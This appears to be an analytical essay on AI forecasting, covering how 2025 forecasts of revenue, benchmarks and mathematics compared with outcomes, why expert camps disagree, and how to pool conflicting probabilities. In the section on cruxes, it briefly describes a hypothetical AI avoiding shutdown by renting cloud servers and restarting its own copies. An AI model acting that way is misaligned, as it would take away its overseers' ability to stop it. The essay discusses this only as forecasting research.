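Respondents to the 2025 survey made a similar mistake. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes some of the error to the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the right one was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so with the right starting figure they might have forecast as much as $19 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Todd's forecast that the leading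 companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd also counts the share of work done with AI as an underestimate, because most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. That comparison is doubtful because the LEAP question told panelists that AI had assisted with 2% of American work hours in November 2024. Economists later revised that estimate, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Anyone who forecast 4% was therefore predicting that the share would double, but it seems to have risen by about 40%. Their forecast was too low because it started from a bad figure, even though it overestimated growth.

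The range for 2024 includes 5.7%, so the share may hardly have changed. If it did grow by 40%, the experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 may still be too cautious, since reaching it from 5.7% would take growth of about 26% a year.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

In August 2026, 16 months after *AI 2027* appeared, the AI Futures Project published an assessment of its own scenario. According to Todd, the group found that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the world about where the scenario had placed it after 11 to 14 months. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

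If the ratio stayed the same, AI would pass the human level between autumn 2027 and summer 2028 instead of in mid-2027, but there is no particular reason to expect it to stay the same. The months scored so far come before the scenario's sharp acceleration, so a forecaster who expected steady progress and no explosion could have described much of the same period correctly. The part of the scenario that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about cannot be scored yet.

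The single grade also combines overestimates and underestimates. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimated how quickly AI would come to complete longer research tasks in real work at OpenAI. Both can be true, since customers may pay for an AI that needs a lot of supervision.

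### An unsolved problem in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025.

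In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, but mathematicians had not formally validated the result by late October, and he expects validation could take several years. The prize rules also require waiting at least two years after publication, and the only Millennium Prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, though this too is OpenAI's claim.

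If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late, but they didn't necessarily think a solution in 2026 was impossible. Some people with that median may have put 5% on the first two years, and others 0%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve a Millennium Problem or substantially help to solve one, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and many of them cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

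Many of the low forecasters started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or a 4% chance each year. That comes to 9% by the end of 2027 and about 20% by the end of 2030. The base rate describes mathematicians working without AI, yet the panel's median forecasts for those dates are almost the same, close to what someone unaware of the recent progress would have given.

In the summer of 2026, well after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, the best human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, and he calls that forecast woefully off.

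### Claims by company leaders

Company leaders tend to give a date without a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecasts. Outsiders can still check whether the event happened in time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026, five had come due, and the site lists one as a hit and four as misses. The site names no author and uses two AI models to check its grades, so its list of claims is more useful than its grades.

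Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 is the clearest miss. The site counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but it is harder to score because companies did use agents that year and he did not define what joining meant.

In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, an essay from that September, estimates that AI was generating about 40% of code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. Amodei had inside information about what his models could do, but the forecast also depended on how quickly other companies would adopt them. The blogger Zvi, who had no such information, wrote at the time that he would bet against it. Amodei has since said that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, so his forecast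 seems to have been too early for his own industry, but it was much further off for programming as a whole.

The one success on the list is Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard that year, with 35 points out of 42. The bet shows that Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did, but not that he thought it would probably happen.

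The head of Google DeepMind also made a fairly accurate forecast about mathematics. He said in January 2025 that a solution was a year or a year and a half away, and OpenAI announced one about two months after that period ended. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.

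Todd advises assuming that anything the leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months. That fits with four misses out of five, because a leader who is always half a year late will miss every deadline and still be closer to the truth than someone who says ten years. But Musk's claim is most of a year past its deadline, and few people think AI is close to being smarter than every human at everything. The rule also can't be applied to claims about outcomes, because leaders have promised those for later years.

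The best-known miss on the list dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton was wrong to expect that hospitals would stop needing new radiologists, but these figures don't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

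### Fast progress in an ordinary economy

In 2025 most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that none has appeared. He had also predicted that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while.

AI has affected GDP in one way, through investment. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on data centres, chips and software, which adds to GDP immediately, just as building a railway does before any trains run. It doesn't show that AI made anybody else's work more productive.

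Murphy and colleagues describe AI's overall effects on jobs as small, but note signs of a significant fall in hiring of young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The panelists disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy caused the drop.

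AI has spread through the economy as forecasters of slow change, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expected. But this is poor evidence for their view over its rivals, because forecasters of fast change, such as Todd, also expected an ordinary economy in 2026.

AI revenue has grown fast without visibly changing GDP figures because AI companies are still small compared with the economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of American output. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, or about 9% of today's output. By then, either revenue growth will have slowed a lot or AI will be visible in the national accounts.

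Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. It adds that revenue may be a counterexample, since it grew faster than either side forecast. Public concern fits the remark better. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but only about 0.6% did.

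### Why so many forecasts were too low

Scott Alexander gave two explanations for the repeated underestimates. Either forecasters made one large mistake that affected all their AI forecasts, or starting from base rates works badly in this field. The results since 2025 offer some evidence on which is right.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an early Metaculus tournament in which they did so, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same error among participants in the 2022 tournament. LEAP panelists made it again in 2025, and their programming forecasts came two months after the Institute had published its paper about the earlier misses. If forecasters had corrected the error once they saw it, their later forecasts should have been too high as often as too low.

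If each round had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of three underestimates in a row would be 12.5%. If each round had a 90% chance of being too low under the second explanation, that chance would be 73%, and the evidence would favour the second explanation by about 6 to 1. The real ratio is smaller because the rounds overlap in time and the organisers chose tests that AI could barely do, which are the ones AI companies then work hardest to pass.

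However, forecasters in the early Metaculus tournament overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. They were about right on GDP and jobs. A narrower version of the second explanation fits better, namely that base rates from the distant past are poor predictors of how AI performs on tests and what its makers earn, but tolerable predictors of how the rest of the world responds.

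Which past data forecasters use may matter more than whether they use base rates. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose by equal steps, but he now thinks that early in a test's life, going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

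Todd's account gives some support to each explanation. Extending the newest trend would have worked well in 2025 and 2026, so many forecasters didn't use a method that was available to them. But nobody could have extended the faster trend before it began, and a trend that can speed up without warning can also slow down. If a forecaster now raised all her estimates to match the last two years, they would be too high if chips or data ran short.

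Only years in which AI progress falls short of forecasts can settle which explanation is right, and there have been few. Suppose a year's forecasts have a 50% chance of being too low under the first explanation and a 90% chance under the second. Each year of forecasts that are too low then multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 1.8, while each year of forecasts that are too high divides them by five. Four more years of low forecasts would take someone from even odds to about 10 to 1, and one year of high forecasts would then cut those odds to about 2 to 1. Scoring many more questions within one year would add little, because the answers all depend on the same underlying pace of progress.

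Researchers could learn more quickly by following individual forecasters. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions. If they understand AI better than the others, they should also be the most accurate in the next round, including on questions where the right answer turns out to be low. If they were accurate only because they made high forecasts while AI was progressing fast, their forecasts will be too high when progress slows.

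It would also help if some forecasters recorded two forecasts for each question before the result is known, one based on the recent trend and one on a longer history. If the forecasts based on the recent trend keep proving more accurate, the earlier errors came from the choice of history. If both are too low again, AI is accelerating in a way that neither method captures.

### From speed to outcomes

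People who were right about the pace of AI disagree about whether it will turn out well. Yudkowsky won his bet on the Olympiad and expects catastrophe. Amodei, whose predicted dates were too early but closer than most, has put the chance of a very good result at 75%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a warning. According to Epoch AI, three quarters of the 421 people who did well on several of the 2025 tests gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

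The groups that underestimated the pace of AI progress also disagree about whether its effects will be good. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, and about 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public said yes. On the resolved questions, the public had forecast the slowest progress, and superforecasters had also forecast slower progress than occurred.

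In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

A good record of predicting how fast AI advances still has some bearing on whether AI turns out well, because people have less time to make AI safe if it arrives sooner. None of these scored forecasts measures how much difference that time would make.

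The closest thing to a scored forecast about danger concerned OpenAI's risk ratings. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity during the year, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, and the largest error was on weapons. The ratings describe what a model could help a person do, so forecasting them correctly would not have predicted whether anyone would do it.

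## Why forecasters with the same evidence still disagree

Forecasters who predicted AI's recent progress about equally well still disagree about where it leads. One reason may be that they have never properly examined each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 by having two opposed groups argue about AI for eight weeks.

### Eight weeks of argument

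The project had 22 participants in two equal groups. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the concerned group had 11 specialists. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that lasts at least a million years and leaves fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year.

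At the start, the median forecast was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. After they had read background material, debated online and on video calls, and practised summarising each other's arguments, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of the group's move. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

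The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that will have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives some other event a 20% chance. If that event happens, her forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. Her average future forecast is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%, so she expects to learn something even though she expects no change on average. The Institute calculated that a question like this is 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe happens.

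The two groups' best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The Institute points out that if people knew of a question whose answer would probably bring their forecasts closer together, they would already disagree less. To see why, suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both think a certain question is equally likely to be answered yes or no.

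| Answer | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 1.9% | 28.1 points |
| No | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 points |
| Average | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

Learning the answer to a question should bring two forecasters closer, on average, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree, the average gap between their forecasts afterwards will be the same as the gap today, unless an answer would make them swap places. The camps in the 2022 tournament mostly agreed about what would happen before 2030, so they had few questions that could be expected to bring them closer.

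The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would have learned most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said they would respond to real demonstrations. Neither group expected to learn much about catastrophe from AI's near-term economic effects or from most measures of its abilities, so the benchmark and revenue results since 2025 have probably done little to reduce their disagreement.

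Forecasters may argue about the answer to even the best crux. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant. An AI that rents servers from several cloud companies and restarts its own copies would be much easier to build than one that breaks into secure data centres.

The groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population,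 and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

The Institute both lengthened the period and broadened the list of bad outcomes, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the agreement. If the sceptics' 30% risk over the millennium were spread as a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%. Their 0.12% covers only extinction and permanent collapse, so the two figures don't contradict each other. They suggest that a sceptic about extinction may be fairly worried about lesser disasters. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

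The Institute traced much of the disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing than the sceptics to trust arguments with many steps.

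### Economists and AI specialists

The same pattern appears in forecasts of economic growth. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent spent about eight hours forecasting the American economy.

Karger and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects, so they described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, it can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability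 of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

Respondents then forecast annual growth under each scenario, and also "unconditionally", meaning all things considered.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
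| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the late 2020s, economists expected annual economic growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario would be a large change, since growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 25% bigger in 2050. But even these rapid-scenario forecasts are far below what some AI companies consider possible. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year.

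In the explanations that Karger and colleagues collected, economists pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

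Karger and colleagues used these answers to work out why economists' forecasts varied. Each economist is uncertain about which scenario will happen and what growth would be in that scenario, and economists also disagree with one another on both points. These four sources add up to the total variation.

| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
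|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's effects and the rest of the economy | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast rather than disagreement between economists. In the 2030 growth forecasts, about 98% of the disagreement is about what the economy will do at a given level of AI, and 2% is about how fast AI will improve.

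That 2% is small because most of the economists in this survey think that even very capable AI would make only a modest difference to growth. The median economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise. If two economists share that view, but one gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and the other gives it 35%, their growth forecasts differ by just 0.3 points. If both thought rapid AI would bring growth of 15.4%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the same disagreement would move their forecasts about 4 points apart.

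The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that the dispute was mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to his. Both could be right about the people they studied, because Cunningham included AI company insiders who expect far more extreme progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed such people, and that respondents may have pictured different things when they imagined the rapid scenario. Someone who expects AI to stall just past that level and someone who expects superintelligence a year later would both have to choose it.

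One of economists' main reasons for expecting modest growth is "weak links", the idea that the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this idea explains most of the gap between the two camps. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does half of them at no cost. Workers can move to the other half, so output can at most double. Over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If AI did 90% of tasks, output could rise tenfold, adding about 12 points a year, and at 99% it could rise a hundredfold, adding about 26. In this simplified economy, a small disagreement about which tasks AI can never do leads to a large disagreement about growth.

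Charles Jones, who helped develop the weak-link argument, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects its effect on growth to be modest for the next decade or two (Conversable Economist, 2026).

### Starting beliefs

In *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), a writer who doubts that AI will transform growth argues that these debates go nowhere because both sides have weak arguments. People form their views on AI from a lifetime of evidence about how the world works, almost none of it about AI, and a weak argument should not change those views much.

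Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median AI expert said 25% both before and after months of discussion. The median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, so the groups finished further apart than they started.

Two people can interpret new evidence the same way and still disagree widely because they started from different probabilities. Suppose one gives explosive growth a 25% chance and the other gives it 2.5%, and both then see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Their odds go from 1:3 and 1:39 to 1:1 and 1:13, so the first person is now at 50% and the second at about 7%. The gap has grown from 22.5 to about 43 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake. The second person would have needed evidence 13 times as strong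 to reach 50%.

The writer concedes that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is circular, and so also examines the arguments themselves. One is an economic model that Jones published with Christopher Tonetti, in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including inventing things. Under some assumptions, growth in the model rises above 20% a year, and under others it continues as usual. A reader who doesn't already know which assumptions are right will learn little from the model about which outcome to expect.

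Forecasters can start with different beliefs that are each well founded, because their evidence is about different things. An economist who has studied how slowly factories adopted electricity has learned something real about technology, and so has a programmer who has watched AI take over most of her work in a year.

People also have different everyday experiences with AI. *Why Smart People Can't Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution* (Romero, 2026) compares AI to a magic wand that does wonders for its owner but gives his friend a mediocre document. The enthusiast and the sceptic are both honest. Both can read the published benchmark results, but people tend to trust what happened when they tried AI themselves.

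Both groups in the 2023 project said that they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks the most likely reason is that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for someone else to change their mind first, the group can keep its old view long after the evidence has changed.

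### Who joins each side

Some disagreement between groups arises because people's existing views affect which group they join. Suppose 1,000 people consider the danger from AI, and 800 put the risk at 1% while 200 put it at 20%. If half of the worried people go to work on AI safety and only 2% of the others do, the field will have 116 members, 86% of whom put the risk at 20%. A survey of the field would find a median of 20%, although the median of all 1,000 people was 1%.

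The 2023 project had this kind of selection. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the research, and the wider effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. These participants were not meant to be a representative sample of experts, so their 20% estimate shows what some thoughtful, worried people believe, but not how common that belief is.

People may also join a field because they have studied the evidence and found it convincing. We can't tell from the field's median forecast whether its members joined for that reason or because they were already convinced. A better test would be to have outsiders study the arguments and see what they then forecast. The sceptics in the 2023 project did something like this for a median of 80 hours each and barely changed their forecasts. That is some evidence against the idea that anyone who looks closely becomes worried, although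 the Institute had picked these people because they were sceptical.

AI company staff are also self-selected. An engineer who thinks AI progress is about to stall has less reason to join a company that is betting on it, and one who thinks AI will kill everyone may refuse to join. Those who remain are likely to believe that powerful AI is coming and that their employer can handle it. They can believe this sincerely, without being paid to say it.

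Survey results can also depend on who chooses to answer. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They later dropped some who didn't meet their criteria. The 69 economists who took part were younger, less experienced, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location changed them only slightly.

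Such adjustments cannot correct for opinions that nobody measured. If a quarter of all economists expected AI to have dramatic effects, and they were three times as likely as the rest to accept an invitation to forecast those effects, they would make up half of the respondents. The error could also run the other way if sceptics respond more often because they enjoy correcting the hype. With a 3% response rate, even modest differences in willingness to respond could matter, so the forecasts describe the respondents better than economists in general.

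### Money, reputation and motives

Every camp has something to gain from its forecast. Leaders of AI companies need investors to believe that their products will soon be worth enormous sums. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and would struggle to raise money if the danger seemed small. Professional sceptics have built books, audiences and reputations on the claim that others exaggerate. An academic who has argued for one view for years also has something to lose by giving it up.

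Commentators often use these motives to explain away forecasts. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes some of the AI specialists' higher growth forecasts in the Karger study to "talking your own book", or promoting what one has invested in. The specialists' answers only partly fit that explanation. They forecast the highest growth in the rapid scenario for the late 2040s, at 5.3%, but the public, who had nothing to promote, also forecast higher growth than the economists. The specialists also made forecasts that would do little to promote AI. They expected rapid AI to bring 8% unemployment by 2050, against the economists' 6%, and household incomes about $5,000 a year lower than the economists expected. Nearly half of the specialists worked in policy, not at AI companies.

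Critics and defenders of the sceptics also argue about motives. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little to productivity. Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI* describes an article in The Economist that questioned whether his scholarship deserved its reputation, and portrays the effort to discredit him as part of a wider campaign by technology executives, investors and bloggers. Acemoglu himself has raised the interests of AI leaders, whose wealth and influence have grown enormously, in an argument that *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces and answers. Even if both sides are right about their opponents' motives, that doesn't settle how much AI will raise productivity.

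Motives matter most when a listener has to take someone's word. The value of testimony depends on how much more likely the person would be to say it if it were true than if it were false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(says it if true) / P(says it if false)

Suppose a listener gives a 40% chance to the claim that a company's unreleased model can do a researcher's job. If the company's chief executive would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, hearing him say it should raise her estimate only to 41%. If an independent evaluator would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the evaluator instead should raise her estimate to 73%. The executive may well be telling the truth, but his statement carries little information because he would probably have made it even if it were false.

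People should give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. An executive who tells investors that the next model is a disappointment deserves more trust than one who praises it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are a mixed case. When they appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they had founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, disclosed that he had invested in it. They predicted explosive economic growth, which suits such a company, but they put their dates at 2045 or later, which a startup would not ordinarily choose to tell investors.

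A listener can check the steps of an argument without trusting the person who made it. Amodei's claim that a shortage of talent holds back biology rests on the public history of CRISPR and other discoveries, which anyone can examine. If the claim is wrong, it's because the history doesn't support it, not because he has a stake in Anthropic. In Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" began as marketing, since John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a proposal asking for research money. This may be true, and it may be a good reason to distrust the term, which she thinks lumps unrelated technologies together, but the term's origin isn't evidence about whether today's systems can write software.

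Motives can still affect what an author leaves out of an argument. A lawyer can make ten sound points for her client and omit the two that matter most for the other side. Someone who reads an essay by a company leader, a safety organisation or a sceptic should check each step and then look for the best reply from a person with different interests.

Suspicion is also useless when it can explain anything an executive says. Critics can say that he is selling his AI if he calls it safe, and that he is advertising its power if he says it could end the world. Because the suspicion fits both statements equally well, it gives no reason to believe or disbelieve either. Critics would do better to point to a particular claim that the executive would probably not have made if it were true, or would have made even if it were false.

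Some forecasters disagree without accusing each other. Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who expects much larger productivity gains, have disagreed sharply in public, but Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that they "actually agree on many things".

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI is near, they may pay for more data centres, which could make it arrive sooner. If a government believes that a catastrophe is likely, it may act to prevent one.

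In 2017, the consulting firm PwC predicted that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. According to reamby's essay *The AI Expertise Crisis*, the figure spread through policy documents and investor presentations, helped to justify large public investments and influenced national AI strategies. This is weak evidence of how much the forecast affected spending, because it is one essayist's account and governments might have spent much of the money anyway.

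When forecasts influence the outcome, two incompatible forecasts can be equally reasonable. Suppose investors will pay for a huge expansion of computing power only if they think AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, and the chance of AGI by then is 70% with the expansion and 20% without it. If everyone believes a forecaster who says 70%, investors pay and the forecast is correct. A forecast of 20% would also be correct if everyone believed it, because investors wouldn't pay. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about the technology and still differ by 50 percentage points because they expect investors to believe different things.

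Warnings tend to work against themselves. Let f be the published chance of a catastrophe, and suppose that the more alarming the forecast is, the more governments do:

actual chance = 30% − 0.5 × f

| Published forecast | Actual chance once governments respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody listens to forecasts, and 20% is the only forecast that stays correct after people react to it. A forecaster who says 30% prompts people to make the world safer, so her forecast turns out too high. One who says there is no danger leaves the risk at its highest. An optimistic forecast can likewise make a good outcome less likely if it persuades a government to drop its precautions. The figures are invented, but the three concerned participants who lowered their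 estimates in 2023 because policymakers had started paying attention were responding to this kind of effect.

A forecaster can therefore score worse for giving a useful warning. If she publishes a 30% chance of catastrophe, governments act and no catastrophe happens, her Brier score is 0.09. Someone who said 1% and persuaded nobody to act gets a better score, 0.0001. Giving separate probabilities with and without a new law would not fully protect her, because only the forecast for the case that happens can be scored.

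## How to combine forecasts that conflict

When forecasters argue for months without converging, everyone else has several forecasts of the same event. Suppose a reader equally respects three people who put the chance of some AI outcome by 2040 at 70%, 20% and 2%. She could pick one forecast if she had a reason to trust that person more. Otherwise she has to combine the three, and the result can range from about 10% to 31% depending on her method.

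### Four ways to pool

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

That gives 92/3, or 30.7%. The median is the middle forecast, 20%.

A third method uses odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the three forecasts become 2.33, 0.25 and 0.0204. The geometric mean of odds multiplies these and takes the nth root:

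pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The product of the three odds is 0.0119, and its cube root, 0.228, is the combined odds. Dividing 0.228 by 1.228 gives a probability of 18.6%.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves them further from even. With a power of 1.5, the pooled odds of 0.228 become 0.109, a probability of 9.8%. Odds above 1 go up instead, so a pooled forecast of 80% would become 89%.

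The methods differ most in how they treat an extreme forecast. The last column shows what happens if the most sceptical forecaster says 0.02% instead of 2%.

| Method | 70%, 20%, 2% | 70%, 20%, 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.6% | 4.7% |
| The same, extremized (power 1.5) | 9.8% | 1.1% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the three forecasts is right but can't tell which. Each forecast then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the probability of the event is their plain average. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, favors the mean in a similar case where two experts say 1% and 10%. The mean gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

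The median suits a reader who suspects that some of the extreme forecasts are careless, because extreme values have little effect on it. But this also limits the influence of a forecaster who said 99% because she had seen decisive evidence.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that forecasters have the evidence to justify their confidence, and moving from 2% to 0.02% should require evidence about a hundred times as strong. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, because the product of the odds is then zero. In Tetlock's 25-year study of nuclear weapons, 65% of the answers were zero, so this method would have been useless there without some adjustment.

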